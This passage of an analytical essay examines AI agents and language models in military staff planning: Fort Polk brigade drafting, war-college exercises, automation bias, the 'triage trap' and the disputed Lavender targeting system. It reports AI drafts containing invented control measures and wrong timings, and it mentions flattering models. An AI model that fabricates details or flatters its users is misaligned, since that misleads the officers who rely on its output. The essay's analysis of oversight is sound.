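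They start with the running estimate. They write that the Army has found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need to decide, because staffs present raw data instead of conclusions. Collecting data and assembling briefing slides take many hours and little judgement, so agents would take over these tasks first. Intelligence synthesis and course-of-action development are harder to automate because they require interpretation. For these, an agent would build the analysis and an experienced officer would question it. The commander would still decide how much risk to accept. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite an Air Force test in which software planned far faster than officers did, though on data the vendor had prepared.

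The people who produce staff work are often the same people who challenge it. The brigade's logistics officer knows which battalion rounds up its figures because she collects its reports every day. If an agent takes over the collecting, she will need another way to learn this, or she will stay on the staff but no longer know what to challenge.

Partial automation can also create new coordination problems. War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer* describes the risk that interdependent teams will fall out of step if some automate much more than others. Jensen and Strohmeyer cite a similar problem in today's divisions, where the main command post can outpace the logistics and protection staff at outlying posts. If an intelligence agent revises its estimate every minute but fuel figures arrive only twice a day, the plan still depends on old fuel figures.

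Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try a smaller staff built around AI agents in a single headquarters first. A pilot could provide the comparison missing from the CSIS report, especially if a conventional staff worked on the same problems and both staffs had to plan with bad data and broken communications. It would also limit the damage if the idea failed.

### Does an opponent's speed leave no choice?

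Some advocates think there is no time for such caution. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that the first country to use agents well will gain an overwhelming advantage at every level of war. Western headquarters take 24 to 72 hours to complete a decision cycle, and an opponent with agents would act much faster. If that opponent then developed artificial general intelligence, they write, the West could never catch up. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that better weapons cannot save a force whose enemy plans with faster information. Tadross and Strohmeyer acknowledge their commercial interest in Scale AI, which advertises its agents as a way to make decisions in minutes instead of days.

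The article's technical forecast has held up fairly well, since the Pentagon launched Agent Network only 14 months after publication. Faster planning would also help the brigade at the river. If its staff finished the order in one hour instead of 16, the battalions would gain 15 hours to prepare.

But the vehicles would cross the river no faster, and a quick plan can still serve a bad strategy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the faster air strikes AI made possible in Iran neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. Iran was a weaker opponent, and AI mainly sped up targeting there, so the finding doesn't rule out a larger effect in a war with China. But it makes it hard to assume that faster decisions alone win wars.

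The claim that a late adopter can never recover is weaker still. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the competition depends much more on how broadly a force integrates AI than on who fields it first. A force a few months behind can still integrate AI broadly. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* calls this outlook "techno-determinist", meaning that it treats a choice about technology as inevitable. Richards and Arrington expect that Chinese staffs that use AI to make up for weak officers will be easy to deceive. Such a staff could produce a plan very quickly but base it on a decoy.

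Even if the speed argument is right, it supports adopting agents but doesn't show that the United States has to remove the officers who check them.

### What happens when something breaks

Richards and Arrington point out that a large staff can lose its network links, or a section chief in the middle of a crisis, and keep working. A small one may have nobody else who understands logistics. Advocates of smaller staffs can reply that a dispersed staff is less likely to be hit at all. An army could also use the savings to duplicate the staff. If agents let ten officers do the work of 40, it could put two complete teams in different places and still expose half as many people. That only works if the army pays for the second team instead of counting its posts as savings.

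Corrupted data is a harder problem because the enemy can mislead the agents without touching the software, by setting up decoy formations or sending false signals. Jensen and Strohmeyer want agents trained to detect deception, along with audit trails that let officers trace each recommendation. Large human staffs also pass on false information, as they did with body counts in Vietnam. But an officer who sees only the agent's map has little chance of spotting a decoy on it. The staff needs a separate source, such as a reconnaissance patrol, and someone with time to review its reports.

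A staff that has stopped planning by hand may be unable to plan when its connection to a distant data centre fails. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* recommends running the agents on models that the unit controls and testing how they perform when cut off from higher command. Its author runs dozens of agents in a basement on six graphics cards and a stack of small desktop computers. Local hardware would keep the agents running, but they would still lack reports from any battalion that the enemy had jammed.

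*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), from the US Army War College, argues that language models cannot yet justify a major reorganisation because they lack reliable calculation, geospatial reasoning and long-term memory. Its evidence comes partly from 2025 war games with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Wilcox and Metcalf call that evidence anecdotal and acknowledge that the technology has moved on. Newer models are far better at calculation, and agents can leave it to other programs, so the objection about calculation is now much weaker.

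Wilcox and Metcalf's point about ownership has held up better. The officer who briefs a plan has to understand it and live with the consequences, however good the model was. They therefore tell planners to work without the model whenever it starts to weaken their understanding of the plan. A staff can do this only if it still has enough officers to plan without the model.

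## The case for AI as a drafting aid under human authors

One way to keep officers able to plan without the model is to have them keep writing the plans. On this view, AI should do the clerical work of turning information and decisions into the documents the Army requires, while humans should do the conceptual work of deciding what the unit will attempt, where it will concentrate its strength and what risks it will accept. The staff stays about the same size but has more time.

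*How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (From the Green Notebook, 2025) describes a modest everyday use, in which an officer starts with a few bullets or a voice memo and the model turns them into a point paper or a formal memorandum. Planning stays "human-centered". The reported savings on paperwork can be large. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, told a conference that his team's spot-report agent had cut a 20-minute job to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk. An agent built with the 101st Airborne's cyber officers cut another workflow from 100 hours to 15. These are the builder's own figures, and they cover single tasks. A brigade from the same division has tried AI in most steps of its planning.

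### A brigade at Fort Polk

In April 2026 the division's 3rd Mobile Brigade fought a simulated battle against the resident opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on the brigade staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described for West Point's Modern War Institute how they used AI there. The staff took about 23 hours to produce each of three complete operations orders. That left two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units, and the captains say it was much faster than most brigades manage at the centre.

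Twelve hours into planning a defence, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through the operation for 20 minutes. He covered the terrain, routes, objectives and sequence of events, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and an AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders worked from the transcript. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format.

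That was one of five tasks the staff gave to AI:

1. **Reading the division's order.** A tool listed the tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines, including tasks that the order implied without stating. Officers checked the list, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order.
2. **Drafting the mission analysis.** A separate tool sorted the documents into a structured draft, so the operations officer went into the briefing with a working product instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Officers still confirmed the essential tasks and judged the assumptions and risks.
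3. **Turning speech into an order.** The captains think this use most deserves the Army's attention. Commanders work out a plan by talking and correcting themselves, and some of their intent gets lost when somebody else converts it into five formal paragraphs.
4. **Producing the supporting documents.** Once officers had settled the plan, AI drafted warning orders, timelines and the tables that synchronise units. Every change to a plan affects all of these, and staffs normally spend hours keeping them consistent.
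5. **Asking awkward questions.** The executive officer had a tool generate questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to the meeting where the sections coordinate their work.

Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, told reporters in June that the personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections had each built their own bot for the exercise (transcript in Wright, 2026, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*). The time saved on documents let the staff war-game for a little over four hours on average. The brigade finished its order 72 hours before the defensive battle, whereas brigades at the centre usually publish theirs at about the time enemy reconnaissance sets out. The battalions used the extra days to rehearse and to build more obstacles than they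 had planned.

### Why officers built the courses of action by hand

The commander, the plans officer and the operations officer worked out the courses of action together at the map rather than asking AI for them. In this step, the headquarters decides which effort is decisive and what the reserve will do. The captains explain that it depends on tactical imagination, an eye for terrain, an understanding of the enemy and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. The brigade also kept AI from determining the commander's intent, authorising fires, accepting risk or signing orders. The captains argue that command responsibility cannot be delegated to a machine, whatever the regulations permit.

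The more practical reason Bell gave reporters was that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) made this the headline, although Bell's staff had used AI in most of the other planning steps and even to look for weaknesses in the finished courses of action.

If models learn to read terrain as well as a good planner does, Bell's objection disappears. The Army is already testing AI-generated plans. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), its scientists took COA-GPT, a plan generator they had earlier tried in a strategy game, to an exercise at Fort Irwin in California that July. The captains' argument from responsibility would still apply if models improved,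 but it mostly supports leaving the choice with the commander, who could pick from a list of machine-made options and still accept the risk herself. A better reason for building the options by hand is that the officers who do so remember which alternatives they rejected and why, and can tell her when she asks.

Building courses of action by hand was a rule the staff followed. The captains call it their most important finding, but neither they nor Bell describe comparing the hand-built plans with AI-generated ones.

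### What went wrong, and what the timings show

The captains found four kinds of error in the AI's output:

- wrong unit designations
- inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate an advance)
- invented names for control measures, the boundaries and points that keep units out of each other's way, which sounded plausible but were not in the original order
- travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes

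The captains call the problem "hidden confidence" because the wrong passages read as smoothly as the right ones. Any of these errors could make two units fail to meet up or fire on each other. At the river crossing, a 45-minute error could bring the tanks to the bridge after their artillery support had stopped. The section chiefs caught the mistakes, and the captains credit this to training and a refusal to treat AI output as already checked.

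All four are clerical errors, unrelated to whether the defence was a good idea. Clerical tasks take little judgement, but a model may still do them unreliably, and its mistakes may still cause harm. Cody Nichols, who wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates instead of tools, reports in War on the Rocks that in one set of tests an Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice on a task that takes a person ten seconds. Some clerical work is at least easy to check, since ordinary software can compare every unit name in a draft with a list, but checking a travel time requires somebody to redo the calculation.

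The Fort Polk evidence comes from participants, and no second staff planned the same operations without AI for comparison. The captains do not say how many errors they found or how many hours they spent looking, and they cannot count the errors that nobody noticed. Bell also gives a shorter time for the warning order than they do, under half an hour, though the two accounts may refer to different orders. The brigade had spent a year building AI into its planning. It also had more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, and Geronimo never found its command posts, so AI can't be given much of the credit for the successful defence. The claim that AI saved drafting time is more believable, because the staff can see how long a draft takes.

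The conditions also favored the software. The tools ran on a connected, unclassified network, and the brigade's main planning post spent the first four days at an airfield before moving into the exercise area. The captains share the worry about losing the connection in war, and add that careless use of commercial models could expose secrets. They want a brigade to keep a single authoritative version of each document, name a person to validate each type of product, and rehearse planning without the tools. They think a brigade that adopts AI before it has such document controls is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it.

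### Which planners used the tool

Section chiefs at Fort Polk caught the AI's errors, but students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College often used AI in fields that were not their own. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) covers the college's 2024–25 academic year, when the college ran five planning exercises and gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of them. Joseph Chapa taught at the college and Sofia Cantu was a graduate. They used surveys of the students and the vendor's record of how often people used the tool.

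Students used the model most during mission analysis, when a team is still gathering ideas, and less as the team settled on a plan. The few who kept using it in the later stages reported getting better answers, perhaps because they were the most persistent or the most skilled. Many others were enthusiastic at first and then frustrated when they couldn't get a useful product out of it. Students also tended to ask each other a question before asking the model.

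Expertise greatly affected how useful people found the tool. An Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much more eager to use it when he was assigned to be a logistics or information planner in an exercise. In the final and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and found the model's answers redundant.

Chapa and Cantu conclude that planning teams need to change to get much out of AI. They recommend ready-made prompts, training by more experienced colleagues, and fixed points at which a team must compare its own work with the model's. Those points would include comparing courses of action and assessing risk, so AI would be much closer to the conceptual work than it was in the brigade.

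They give no figures for participants or usage, and a student exercise differs considerably from a brigade under attack. Still, it is plausible that people wanted the tool most where they knew least, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human checking. An artillery officer filling in as a logistician can learn a lot from a clear explanation of fuel planning, but he is unlikely to notice if it is wrong. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught invented control measures because they knew the real ones.

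### The action officer's five stages

Samuel Canter, a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon, applies a similar division to office work. In War on the Rocks, he breaks an action officer's job into five stages and tests each one on a task he once received. The task was to merge separate operational and intelligence reports into a new decision-support tool by a fixed date, and the effort failed completely.

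| Stage | What went wrong | Where Canter would use AI | What he would leave to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A deputy signed the memo days before leaving office and named no contacts | Asking executives for missing guidance; starting predictable tasks on time | Ownership of the task |
| Assignment | It went to the wrong offices and arrived weeks overdue | Sending tasks to the right office | Cases that fit no office |
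| Analysis | The idea was new and got too little original thought | Breaking down a problem that the officer has already framed; criticising the plan | Framing the problem |
| Deliverable | It needed technology that did not exist and burdened senior executives with reports | Drafting papers and adapting them to the reader | Knowing what the organisation will fund and accept |
| Implementation | It had strict metrics but no body to oversee them | Collecting updates into a status report | Making people care about the result |

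Canter is most confident about assignment, where he expects software with access to organisation charts and regulations to outperform a human consistently. He worries most about analysis, and wants the officer to work out who, what, when, where and why before using the model, because a staff that starts with the model's text may be unable to explain its own conclusions. He also expects models that flatter their users to worsen a hierarchy's "yes men" problem.

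AI would have got Canter's failed task to the right desk sooner and might have improved the analysis. But Canter doubts that it would have changed the outcome, and thinks heavy automation would probably have made a bad idea look official. This is only one anecdote, but it helps put the time savings at Fort Polk in perspective, because drafting a paper faster doesn't help if the paper shouldn't be written at all.

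He goes further than most supporters of this view and suggests that an automated system might recognise when a late answer would do more harm than an incomplete one, and leave some offices out of the coordination. He would use older, rule-based software for this, whose reasoning people can trace. He admits that the idea carries political danger. It also makes routing more than clerical work, because the choice of offices determines whose objections the executive hears.

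### Can drafting be separated from deciding?

A draft has to leave things out, and whoever chooses what to leave out influences the decision. How much influence the model has depends on what it is given to work from. The plans officer at Fort Polk had already decided what he wanted when he talked for 20 minutes. The model could garble the plan, but the staff could check the draft against the transcript and their own memories.

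Bell's intelligence section, by contrast, used a bot that processed more than 25,000 drone reports in ten days. A person reading all of them would have had to finish one every 35 seconds, day and night. The section's officers had to rely on the bot to pick out what mattered, so the officers planning by hand at the map were using information about the enemy that the bot had helped to select.

Summaries can also omit qualifications that a planner needs. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), on the use of language models in financial analysis, cites Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that AI summaries of scientific studies often omit details that limit a study's scope. At the river crossing, a summary that mentioned one enemy company but not the age of the drone footage behind that report would be dangerous, even though it was accurate and concise.

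Instructions can cause omissions too. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley describe an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students carried out a mission analysis by hand in about five hours, while two students with AI agents took two hours. The AI team's briefing unintentionally left out risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley traced such gaps to the agents' instructions. The agent that compiled the briefing had access only to the other agents' output, not the original order, so it could not recover what they had missed.

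A draft's emphasis is harder to notice than a missing section. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, draws on real campaign planning at US Forces Japan, where he and other planners used Claude and several other models. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy, often all at once. When the planners had the models define the command's purpose, each draft was coherent and defensible, but each put one role above the others, a choice no commander had made. Denzel has watched staffs treat such drafts as an acceptable substitute for a decision. He thinks better data or prompts won't solve this, because priorities come from a commander and can't be found in the documents.

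His solution is for planners to generate several rival drafts, find where each one breaks down, and take that conflict to the commander. In Japan, they eventually recommended that the command accept three separate roles, each with its own missions, instead of forcing them into one. This is a good use of drafts that take little effort to produce, but it gives AI a central part in the conceptual work. It also requires planners who know the command well enough to see what is wrong with a fluent draft.

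Defenders of AI drafting can fairly reply that human drafters have always selected facts too. A captain who writes the first draft of an intelligence summary also decides which facts the commander won't see. An article in Small Wars Journal compares an unchecked AI to an unchecked or inexperienced planner, who can do outsized damage to a plan. Weist and Kepley accept that a polished draft can conceal trade-offs that a human staff would have argued about, but they say officers should treat it with the same scepticism as any other staff recommendation and use the time they save to frame the problem better. Fort Polk offers some support for this, since Bell's staff spent some of its time war-gaming and the executive officer used AI to find weaknesses in the plan.

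The comparison with an inexperienced planner works only if someone can answer questions about the draft. A commander can ask a captain what he left out. With an AI draft, she has to ask the officer who validated it, and he will know only if he has read the sources or written down his own view beforehand. The captains at Fort Polk recommend naming a validator, so the commander would know whom to ask, but the validator may still not know the answer.

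So it matters a great deal whether the officers think through the problem before the tool drafts. The Fort Polk staff had done their thinking before they dictated the order, but in mission analysis they began with the tool's draft and refined it. The captains regard that head start as a benefit, because a staff facing blank paragraphs under a deadline works less well. Canter would have the officers frame the problem first, which gives them some protection against anchoring on the draft. Under that approach, the brigade's logistics officer would spend a minute or two noting which battalion rounds up its fuel figures before she asked for a draft annex.

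## The case that human approval becomes a formality

Analysts who expect approval to become a formality think officers in busy headquarters will stop making most checks on AI-drafted work. Officers would keep the authority to refuse a draft but would no longer know enough about it to use that authority. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that US commanders answer such worries by saying AI supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, without controlling it. But Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that a human in the loop can create a "false sense of security", because putting a person in front of a machine doesn't by itself remove the risk.

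### How checking turns into nominal approval

An officer who reviews a finished draft can miss problems she would have noticed while writing it. To write a fuel annex, for example, she has to get a figure from every battalion, so she notices when one is late. If she reviews a completed annex instead, she sees a figure in every row and may not learn that one was late. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes the general change as a move from assembling the picture to interpreting it. Officers who assembled the picture also knew which parts had little information behind them, and that knowledge can be lost when they only interpret it.

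Some drafts are also hard to check however much time the reviewer has. If software labels an object in an image as a tank, an operator can look at the image, but nobody can look up whether a course of action will work. Pfaff thinks officers therefore judge a course of action almost entirely by how well it fits their own experience.

Language models are very good at producing plans that look familiar. When a captain runs out of time, the draft usually shows it in a vague paragraph or an odd change of style, so the commander can see where to ask questions. The captains at Fort Polk found that a model's draft has no such signs. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), says that such text "washes away signals about who the author is", which analysts need when they evaluate a report. Asking the model to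 explain itself may not help much. Hill and Blair's *Alien Oracles* (2025) compares some AI explanations to what parents tell children about Santa Claus, because they are satisfying and easy to follow but unrelated to how the model produced its answer.

An order may also contain too much to check in the time available. Suppose an operations order contains 200 checkable statements and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes, but the brigade at the river crossing had only about three hours to write its order. AI drafting can free time for checking, as it apparently did at Fort Polk, but a commander can also use that time to issue the order sooner or ask for more options. Wartime pressure makes those uses more likely. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of any conflict, a force works through its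 prepared target list and starts demanding new targets.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, argues that short decision windows and automation bias systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It describes people who watch a machine act and can step in to stop it. A staff with hours to review an order is in a better position, as long as it keeps that time.

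Good AI drafts make approval more of a formality. An officer who has found nothing wrong in 40 drafts will probably read the next one faster, which is partly reasonable, since she may have better uses for her time. But people can cut their checking far too much. Washington Technology cites Wharton researchers who describe a "cognitive surrender" in which users of language models spent less and less time checking answers, and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong.

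Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a similar effect in NASA flight-deck experiments. Some crews had electronic checklists with automated cues, and others had paper ones. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists made more mistakes and talked less before deciding. The drop in discussion should worry a staff at least as much as the mistakes, because war-gaming and reconciling the order both depend on officers contradicting each other.

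Hay adds that commanders have a career incentive to follow the software. A commander who trusts her own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, but one who followed the software can say she used the most advanced tool available.

### Options the commander never sees

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is about what the draft leaves out, whereas the problems above are errors that a careful enough reader could find in the draft. Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses "triage trap" to mean a way of working in which AI determines which options reach the commander before she weighs any.

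He distinguishes this from automation bias. Suppose the software scores an attack on the bridge higher than a crossing at the ford. If the commander sees both plans and picks the bridge because of its score, despite good evidence for the ford, she shows automation bias. If the software discards the ford and gives her three versions of the bridge attack, she is in a triage trap. She could read all three carefully and still not learn that the ford was an option.

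In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in the Iraq war trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Talbert doesn't count this as a triage trap, because the crews had the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight. His example of software hiding the evidence comes from a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A role-player in a simple disguise left by a side exit with head lowered, and the system moved that camera's feed down its list. Another sensor later suggested that the person had gone, and an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised an uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof. The analyst found the role-player in the footage only because a separate sensor prompted a search and the original recording was still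 available.

Human staffs also discard options, but an officer who argued on Monday afternoon for crossing at a ford is still in the headquarters that evening and can raise the idea again. When software discards that option, a record of it survives only if someone designed the system to keep one.

Training officers to be sceptical therefore won't solve the problem. Talbert wants doctrine to specify what the software has to show, such as competing hypotheses, alternative targets and its own uncertainty. He also proposes some safeguards for the moment of approval:

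- The person who finds a target should not be the person who authorises the strike.
- The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.
- The decision-maker should give a one-sentence reason before authorising, and should stop if she can't.

He would also make it as easy to question a target as to approve it, since people will mostly approve if questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one. He accepts that these steps take people and time, that some make no sense in missile defence, and that tired units will carry them out without thinking.

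Safeguards at the moment of approval mostly counter automation bias, because by then the software has already chosen what the reviewer sees. Only rules on what the software must show address the triage trap itself, and they are hard to write. The Air Force experiment produced about 300 ranked solutions per problem, which left out very little but was more than any commander could have read. Such a list has to be shortened, so a staff could reasonably ask for a few options that differ in kind and a short record of what the software rejected and why.

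### Two exercises at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf saw both problems on 18 July 2025, when officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a war game about the Pacific. One team had Scale AI's Donovan, which ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start because of lessons from earlier experiments, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

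Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored the limits on resources. The team adopted it as a starting point and noticed the flaw only about 30 minutes into play. Even then, one member deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the delay nearly made the team lose the game. The review did eventually work, since the players found the flaw themselves. The remark is still worrying because the player made it after the team had noticed the flaw, which makes it a clear case of automation bias as well as anchoring.

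In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course had to draft American policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their papers never mentioned Taiwan; the scenario didn't either, and neither did Donovan. The lead facilitator noticed the gap and commented that student proposals had tended to leave Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

The exercise Wilcox and Metcalf describe better illustrates that officers and software can miss the same thing, in which case checking one against the other won't reveal it. The students knew about Taiwan but overlooked it, as Donovan did, and it took someone who had watched earlier classes to notice. The students didn't simply accept what Donovan gave them, because their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that a language model cannot suggest a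 factor that nobody has given it a reason to consider, however people prompt it. That goes too far, because any large model's training text connects China with Taiwan many times over, and a question about regional interests might well have been enough for Donovan to mention it.

As Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge, the evidence is anecdotal. It consists of one team's mistake and one class's omission. A current model would be more likely to account for the resource limits, but a player inclined to trust the machine would also have more reason to trust a better one.

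### When a better draft leaves more errors

An invented example shows how improving the software can make the final order worse. Take the order with 200 checkable statements. Each statement is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer catches any given error with probability d. The expected number of errors left in the signed order is then

E = 200 × p × (1 − d).

| Draft and review | p | d | Expected errors in the draft | Expected errors after review | Chance that at least one survives |
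|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker draft, careful reading | 2% | 90% | 4 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Better draft, quick reading | 1% | 50% | 2 | 1 | 63% |
| Better draft, fairly careful reading | 1% | 80% | 2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Excellent draft, no reading | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18% |

The better draft has half as many errors, but its reviewer reads quickly and misses 50 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent before, so more errors get through. The reviewer would have to catch at least 80 per cent of the errors in the better draft to let through no more than before.

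In the last row, a good enough draft approved unread does better by this measure than a weak draft reviewed carefully. This counts against the view that approval must always involve close checking. The case against nominal approval therefore depends partly on how good the drafts are, and also on assumptions in the formula that favor the software.

The formula treats every error as equally serious, although misspelling a village matters far less than putting a fuel point on the tanks' road. It also assumes that the reviewer fixes every error she catches and never introduces one by changing a correct statement. The last column, unlike the expected number, requires errors to be independent. In a real order, errors cluster, since one wrong fuel total may appear in six annexes.

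It also assumes that d is the same for all errors. As models improve, they will probably stop making the mistakes that are easiest to see, such as a unit name that doesn't exist. The remaining errors will be harder to find, so d will fall even if the officer reads just as carefully. Finally, an option that the draft leaves out is not one of the 200 statements, so a staff could reach E = 0 and still sign an order for the wrong crossing.

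### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation that human approval in war was nominal concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. The Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call published their investigation in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which excerpts the investigation, reports that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists of suspected militants and did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One source said the human role was often only a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male.

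Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays similar accounts that sources gave the *Guardian*. One source said they had added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign off on it. Afterwards, superiors shouted for more targets. At its peak, the sources said, the system listed 37,000 people as potential targets.

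The Israeli military disputes most of this. In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says it is not a list of people whom forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently, and its procedures call for a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike. On 7 April, a spokesman defended the use of Lavender (UPI, 2024).

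Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, compares the accounts. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan say tools like Lavender contribute only to a very early stage, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers review the proposals in a "target room". Mimran says the reviewers sometimes reject proposals. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both sides may be largely right, with the military describing how the process should work and the sources describing how people used it in the first weeks. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

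Elliott's evidence on speed is less decisive than it looks. The air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at once. He finds diligent review at that pace implausible. But his figures allow nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, which is short for a decision to bomb a home but about 50 times as long as 20 seconds. The total also includes targets of every kind, and the military had probably validated some of them before the war.

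Cox, a former military lawyer who says he took part in thousands of target reviews, objects to Elliott's analysis in a comment beneath it. He writes that not every file needs a lawyer and that scholars should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution. He finds it just as reasonable to think that the IDF used the technology to improve its targeting, which can reduce harm to civilians. There is also experimental evidence against deference. In a study whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica targeting system tended to distrust its advice, though they weren't under the pressure the sources describe.

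Records of when each analyst opened and approved a file would settle much of the argument. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the evidence suggests that the IDF prioritised speed over accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems. Neither the 20-second figure, which comes from one anonymous source, nor a directive requiring independent examination shows how long examinations typically took.

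The allegations are most useful to staff work for what they describe about pressure from commanders. If the sources are right, commanders shouted for more targets and cut the checking time, and the software made it possible to meet their demand. Talbert likewise attributes the triage trap more to institutions than to technology. Brigade staff should find it easier to protect time for review, because they produce one operations order every day or so rather than dozens of names an hour.

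### Did commanders ever understand what they signed?

People less worried about nominal approval can point out that commanders have always signed work they didn't fully understand. Napoleon could not have checked all of Berthier's troop numbers, and the commander at the river took her casualty estimate largely on trust. Hill and Blair give an example from 1863, when General Sherman thought Grant's plan to march on Vicksburg without a secure supply line was reckless. He carried it out because he knew and trusted Grant, and Vicksburg fell.

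Hill and Blair argue that commanders could learn to trust AI plans they can't follow if the plans survive independent checks. Just as artillery crews fire only when separately calculated solutions agree, several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, and a person would step in when they disagreed. Hill and Blair expect that without such checks, people will either rubber-stamp the output or slow it to human speed.

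Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, also thinks understanding matters less than people assume. He argues that explanations mainly help engineers, while soldiers need to be able to predict how a system will behave, which they learn by training closely with it. Human soldiers aren't fully predictable either. Kahn gives an example in which human control makes things worse. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, an F/A-18 pilot has to keep both hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot could.

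These are good arguments for letting software do some jobs without close supervision. But a record of past success is much weaker evidence for a planning tool than for a flight computer. A catapult launch happens over and over in nearly the same way, and everyone can see whether the aircraft flew, while a brigade may seize only one defended river crossing in a war. Pfaff adds that we can learn little about a plan from its result, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern.

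Cross-checking can help catch errors that one model makes and another doesn't but, like the staff's own reconciliation, it misses a wrong input that the models share. Two artillery crews with the same wrong map coordinates will agree with each other. Sherman was also better placed than a commander with several matching printouts, because he knew Grant and had formed his own view of the plan before he went along with it.

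The reply does defeat the demand that a commander understand everything she signs, since no commander could. Her signature meant something because the logistics officer had collected the fuel reports, the engineer had looked at the ford, and they had argued about it in front of her. If those officers still do that work, her approval of a machine-written order is no more of a formality than it was before. But if they too start approving drafts they haven't checked, an order may carry five or six signatures without anyone having read it properly. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* makes a related point about weapons, calling it "structurally fragile" to rely on a last-minute override by an operator who knows no more than the system does.

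The section chiefs' checking therefore matters more than the commander's, and the Army could measure it. Hay argues in his Modern War Institute article that the combat training centres should test how soldiers use AI under stress, for instance by comparing units short of sleep with rested ones. The trainers could plant known errors in the drafts and count how many each section caught. That would give a measured value of d to replace the invented one.

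## Are AI-drafted plans sound?

How much checking an order needs also depends on how often the draft is wrong. The closest thing to a public measurement comes from the US Air Force, which since April 2025 has run a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers build planning tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try them on simulated problems. The problems mostly concern which weapon should strike which target and what support it needs. They are narrower than a brigade's order, which makes the answers easier to score.

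### Speed and viability in the DASH experiments

In the first experiment, coders from industry and the Air Force built AI agents for staff officers to use in high-pressure scenarios, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force claimed the tools made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

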